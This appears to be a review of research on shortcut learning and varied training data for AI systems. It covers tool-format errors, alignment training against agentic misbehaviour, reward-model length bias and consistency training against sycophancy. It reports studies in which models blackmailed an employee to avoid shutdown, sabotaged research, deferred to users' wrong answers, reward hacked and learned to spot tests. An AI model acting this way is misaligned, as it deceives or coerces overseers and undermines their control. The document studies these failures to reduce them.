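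A regularity that covered 90% of the training data often did no harm. An unnecessary date doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a model can learn to include one without lowering its score. Performance fell sharply when the habit conflicted with the task, as when nearly every training answer was "no answer". The researchers did not test augmentation, but it would have roughly the same effect as reducing a regularity from 90% to 10%. On that basis, augmentation would have raised SFT's score by 36 points in one case and not at all in several others.

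The 10% of examples without the regularity may also have protected the models. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models such as BERT resist shortcuts by generalising from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what most agents pursued. A few variants may therefore prevent much of the shortcut learning, provided that they break the regularity behind the shortcut.

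### An unfamiliar editing tool

AI coding assistants change files by sending instructions to software tools, each of which requires a particular format. In *Better Models* (July 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher reported that two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, had trouble with the format used by Pi, a coding program that can run different models. They sometimes added invented fields, such as "requireUnique", to the editing instructions they sent to Pi. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the instructions because of the extra fields. None of Anthropic's older models made this mistake.

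Ronacher suspects that the newer models trained too narrowly, mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, or something similar. Claude Code's editing tool takes one replacement at a time and has an optional extra field, while Pi's takes a list of replacements and has no such field. Claude Code silently discards fields it doesn't recognise. A model that added an unrecognised field in training would still complete the task and earn its reward, so training wouldn't discourage the habit.

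If Ronacher is right, this is shortcut learning in a skill, because the model came to rely on one tool's format that worked throughout training but not in another program. But Anthropic has not published the details of this training, and the evidence comes from a few recorded sessions. In one session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, while simple requests to edit a file never produced the error. Ronacher also notes that the extra fields appear just after a long passage of quoted text, a technically awkward place that could contribute to the problem.

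A strict mode that prevents the model from writing unknown fields eliminated the errors in his tests. This fixes the problem for one tool but doesn't change what the model has learned. Testing the hypothesis would require training two otherwise identical models, one with a single editing format and one with many, and comparing them on a format absent from their training. The test would also need to vary separately whether the training software tolerates mistakes, since a model could train on many formats and still learn that stray fields are not penalised.

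## Varied training situations for the behaviour of AI assistants

Developers also train AI assistants to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive people, among other behaviours. An assistant that behaves well throughout this training may have learned a principle, or only how to act in the kind of situation it was trained on. The difference may not show until the situation changes, as with the CoinRun agents that kept running to the wall where the coin had always been in training.

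*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training situations for harmless behaviour were chats with a user. The models then sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they worked as agents, using software tools to act on their own. In one test, Claude read a company's email and learned that an employee was having an affair and was about to shut Claude down. In some runs, Claude tried to stop him by threatening to expose the affair.

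The researchers concluded that the main cause of this behaviour was a gap in the safety training, rather than another part of the training encouraging it by accident. In situations unlike the safety training, the model seems to fall back on what it learned from internet text, including stories about AIs that turn on people. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name has nothing to do with whether sabotage is wrong, so the model's good behaviour depended partly on an irrelevant feature.

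### Near-copies of the test and advice about dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like those in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In every transcript, the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. This training lowered the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the tests only from 22% to 15%.

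The researchers then had the model generate better responses to the same kind of scenario, with extra instructions such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant discussed the ethics of its choice instead of just ignoring the bad option. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

In another dataset, the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. A typical user is a security engineer for a power grid who asks whether automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant only gives advice, and has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

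| Training set | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies, plain responses (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice conversations (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice conversations, user prompts not revised | 2% |
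| Advice conversations, responses not revised | 19% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. They also did better on a broader automated assessment of behaviour, where the near-copies brought little benefit. For a model trained on near-copies, the tests are almost in-distribution, so a good score can be misleading. Anthropic had this problem with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on near-copies. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

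The table suggests that these results come mainly from the responses rather than from variety. The rate fell from 15% to 3% when only the responses changed and the kind of scenario stayed the same. In the last row, the situations are as unlike the test as those in the full advice set, but the rate is 19%, barely below the original 22%. That row left out the revision step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The near-copies did not go through this revision either, so the advice set may have needed less text because of its better responses, its different situation or both.

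### Unused tools and varied instructions

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an experiment that is data augmentation in the strict sense. They started with reinforcement learning exercises in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. Most had no system prompt or only a short one. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives an assistant before the user writes anything.

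The researchers made two changes to the exercises and left the user's message unchanged. They added tool definitions, which tell the model about programs it can call, although no tool was needed or useful. They also wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some of which tried to describe circumstances that would make the harmful request acceptable. The exercises were still chats with a person, so they didn't copy the agent tests.

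Mixing these versions with the originals made scores on the agent tests improve faster during training. The researchers say in their introduction that the change "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". The weaker wording fits the experiment better, since they measured how quickly the scores improved. They made both changes together, so the experiment can't show whether the tools or the system prompts helped more.

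Including unused tools in training examples can plausibly help for the same reason as random backgrounds in photographs. If tools never appear when a model has to refuse something, their absence predicts that caution is needed. Once they appear in some of those examples, they no longer signal a different kind of task. Varying the system prompt is riskier, because the circumstances it describes can make a request acceptable. If they do and the training still rewards a refusal, the model learns to turn down a request it should have helped with.

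All of this evidence comes from one developer's tests of its own models, mostly mid-sized and small ones. Kutasov and colleagues warn that details of Anthropic's training may matter in ways they haven't documented. They also do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (exploit flaws in how its work is scored) if its training environments encourage that.

### Explaining the principle before showing examples

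In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a language model on synthetic documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents discuss the model's specification, a text describing how it should behave and why, and are meant to guide the model as a course title and a textbook guide a student. The researchers then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour. The documents don't alter these examples but may change what the model learns from them.

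Li and colleagues tested the idea with statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. A model could learn from these that it likes affordable things, that it likes American things, or just that it likes certain cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese statements. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

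They also tested open models on scenarios in which an AI email agent discovers that its company may replace it. The fine-tuning used only short conversations without tools. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

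With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar result. This advantage may shrink with more training. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with fine-tuning on written reasoning alone, and the test could no longer distinguish between the methods.

Another comparison is relevant to whether a model needs broader coverage or better reasons. It used specifications that shared the same five rules. One version added explanations of the values behind the rules, and another of the same length added many detailed rules. Both did better than the five rules alone, but explanations were more effective against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

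*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) raises more doubt about how the method works. It describes an attempt to reproduce the cheese experiment on six models, without all the original data and scoring code. On their own, documents about America and cream cheese made models more pro-American, but there was only weak evidence that they changed what the models learned from the later fine-tuning. The results also varied a lot between models.

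Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither stage, 45% after fine-tuning alone, 60% after the documents alone and 65% after both. Fine-tuning adds five percentage points with or without the documents, so the documents haven't changed its effect. If they had made fine-tuning more effective, it would add more after the documents than without them. Li and colleagues found that both stages together worked better than the documents alone, but that is also true in this example.

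### How far training should reach

The online essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that developers should vary the types of decision in training, to include choices such as whether to escape human control or reconsider a goal. It also recommends varying irrelevant context, such as the length and details of a scenario. The essay compares this to training a network to recognise forks. The network can learn what to ignore from examples with new lighting and patterned surfaces, but it also needs forks with two and six tines to learn where the category ends.

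The essay warns that this could backfire in a system that reasons well. Suppose developers reward a model for seeking power during most of its training, then teach it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. A strong reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. The added training would then have given the developers false confidence. According to the essay, broader training will probably help more when it is consistent with everything else the model learns.

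Readers raised a more immediate problem in the comments. One believed that Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at noticing when it was being tested. If so, the training may have contained a shortcut. Invented dilemmas all look somewhat artificial, so a model could learn to behave well whenever a scenario resembles a test. The essay's author agreed that this was bad news and suggested using more varied contexts, but was unsure how much they would help.

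Another commenter asked how anyone would identify the dimensions to vary, since text has no obvious list of them like a photograph's lighting and viewing angle. The author replied with the example of honesty. A model may have separate concepts of being honest and of being honest when someone can tell. Trainers can reward only the honesty they can check, so their examples may fit both concepts equally well.

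### Reward models that prefer long answers

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a separate network that scores its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the answer that people (or another AI model) preferred. A common version turns the difference between two scores into a probability,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

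where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the score. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model can lower its training loss by giving long answers higher scores. The assistant then learns to write at length, whether or not the extra text is useful.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, remove such shortcuts by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. Suppose one prompt asks how to boil an egg and another asks for the capital of Peru. The labels of the new pairs follow simple rules:

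- if both answers belong to the prompt, the original preference stands;
- if only one belongs, it wins, even if people had rejected it in its original pair;
- if neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

When answers are swapped between questions, a long, well-formatted answer about Peru ranks below a plain one about eggs if the question is about eggs. The swap varies length, formatting and stock phrases all at once, so nobody has to list the shortcuts.

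In the original data, the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. The method can turn each original pair into eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. The longer answer wins half of the eight new pairs on average, so it would win about 51% of all pairs with a winner, since $(60 + 8\times 50)/9 \approx 51$. In practice, Liu and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged badly, which raised the total from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

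Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When each reward model was used to train an assistant, the one trained with the new model wrote answers 29% shorter on average. The win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but without the adjustment it rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%.

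To test a shortcut other than length, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. When they later put the phrase in front of random answers, the ordinary reward model chose those answers more often than the new one did.

The method assumes that an answer written for one prompt is worse for another, but a polite refusal of one dangerous request may suit a second one well. Swapping answers also teaches a model to recognise relevance more than quality, since it can judge most of the new pairs by topic. This would not directly discourage a preference for answers that agree with the user, because such answers are on topic.

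Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add edits that change quality itself. In their method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or clarity, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. This resembles the counterfactual rewriting of film reviews, with the better version as the winner. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a tie, the loss is

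$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If the better answer is also longer, its length earns it nothing under a question that neither answer addresses.

The table compares three reward models built on Gemma 2 9B and tested on RewardBench.

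| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| With RRM's exchanged answers | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| With Crome's edits | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's advantage over RRM was mostly in safety and reasoning, where an answer can be on topic and still wrong. Crome averaged higher than RRM with all three base models that Srivastava and colleagues tried, but did worse on difficult chat questions in three of six comparisons. In a test with 23 kinds of change that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text, the Crome model in the table was more accurate than RRM on 21.

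Srivastava and colleagues also tried an augmentation in which a language model paraphrases an answer and the two versions are labelled a tie. They point out that the paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which would make the label wrong. Placing existing answers under a new question avoids this risk because it leaves the answers unchanged.

### Agreement with the user

An assistant is sycophantic if it adopts a user's opinion even when the opinion is wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance. For each multiple-choice question, they write a second version in which the user says they like a wrong option. They then use a form of the consistency loss to train the model to respond to both versions in the same way.

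One method records the model's own answer to the plain question and fine-tunes the model to give that answer when the opinion is present. Another trains the model's internal activations to match on the text shared by the versions with and without the opinion. Neither method needs an answer key. The next table shows how often models resisted a wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on the same exam questions without the suggestion.

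| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resists | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Answers from an older model | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| The model's own answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Matching activations | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Both methods helped Gemma considerably, but Gemini had less room to improve and lost a little accuracy. Using answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, cut Gemini's accuracy by 24 points. As in Anthropic's experiments, well-chosen situations did not make up for poor responses.

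The users' suggestions in these tests were always wrong, so a model could score well by ignoring every suggestion. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested correct suggestions as well. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of consistency training, including the two from Google DeepMind. The training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones.

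This follows from the objective, which is lowest when the suggestion has no effect. If a suggestion is right but the model answers the plain question incorrectly, training teaches the model to reject the correct option. This happened with Gemma for 144 of the 239 training questions that came with a correct suggestion. It matters if users are often right, just as removing the background lowers accuracy when the background usually matches the animal.

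The training examples also varied too little, because Gupta and colleagues always put the suggestion before the question. In tests, the models usually resisted suggestions strongly when they came before the answer options and much less when they came after them. For suggestions that had influenced the original Llama model about equally in both places, matching activations removed 82% of the harmful influence before the options and 17% after them. Resistance also carried over less well to other kinds of misleading hint, such as worked examples with wrong answers.

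Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well to begin with. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute applied seven consistency training methods to models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Some of these models had been trained to confirm users' arithmetic on examples where the users were always right, and then confirmed wrong answers too. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, and more often made it worse. But it usually reduced reward hacking. Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement between versions reinforces behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies between them.
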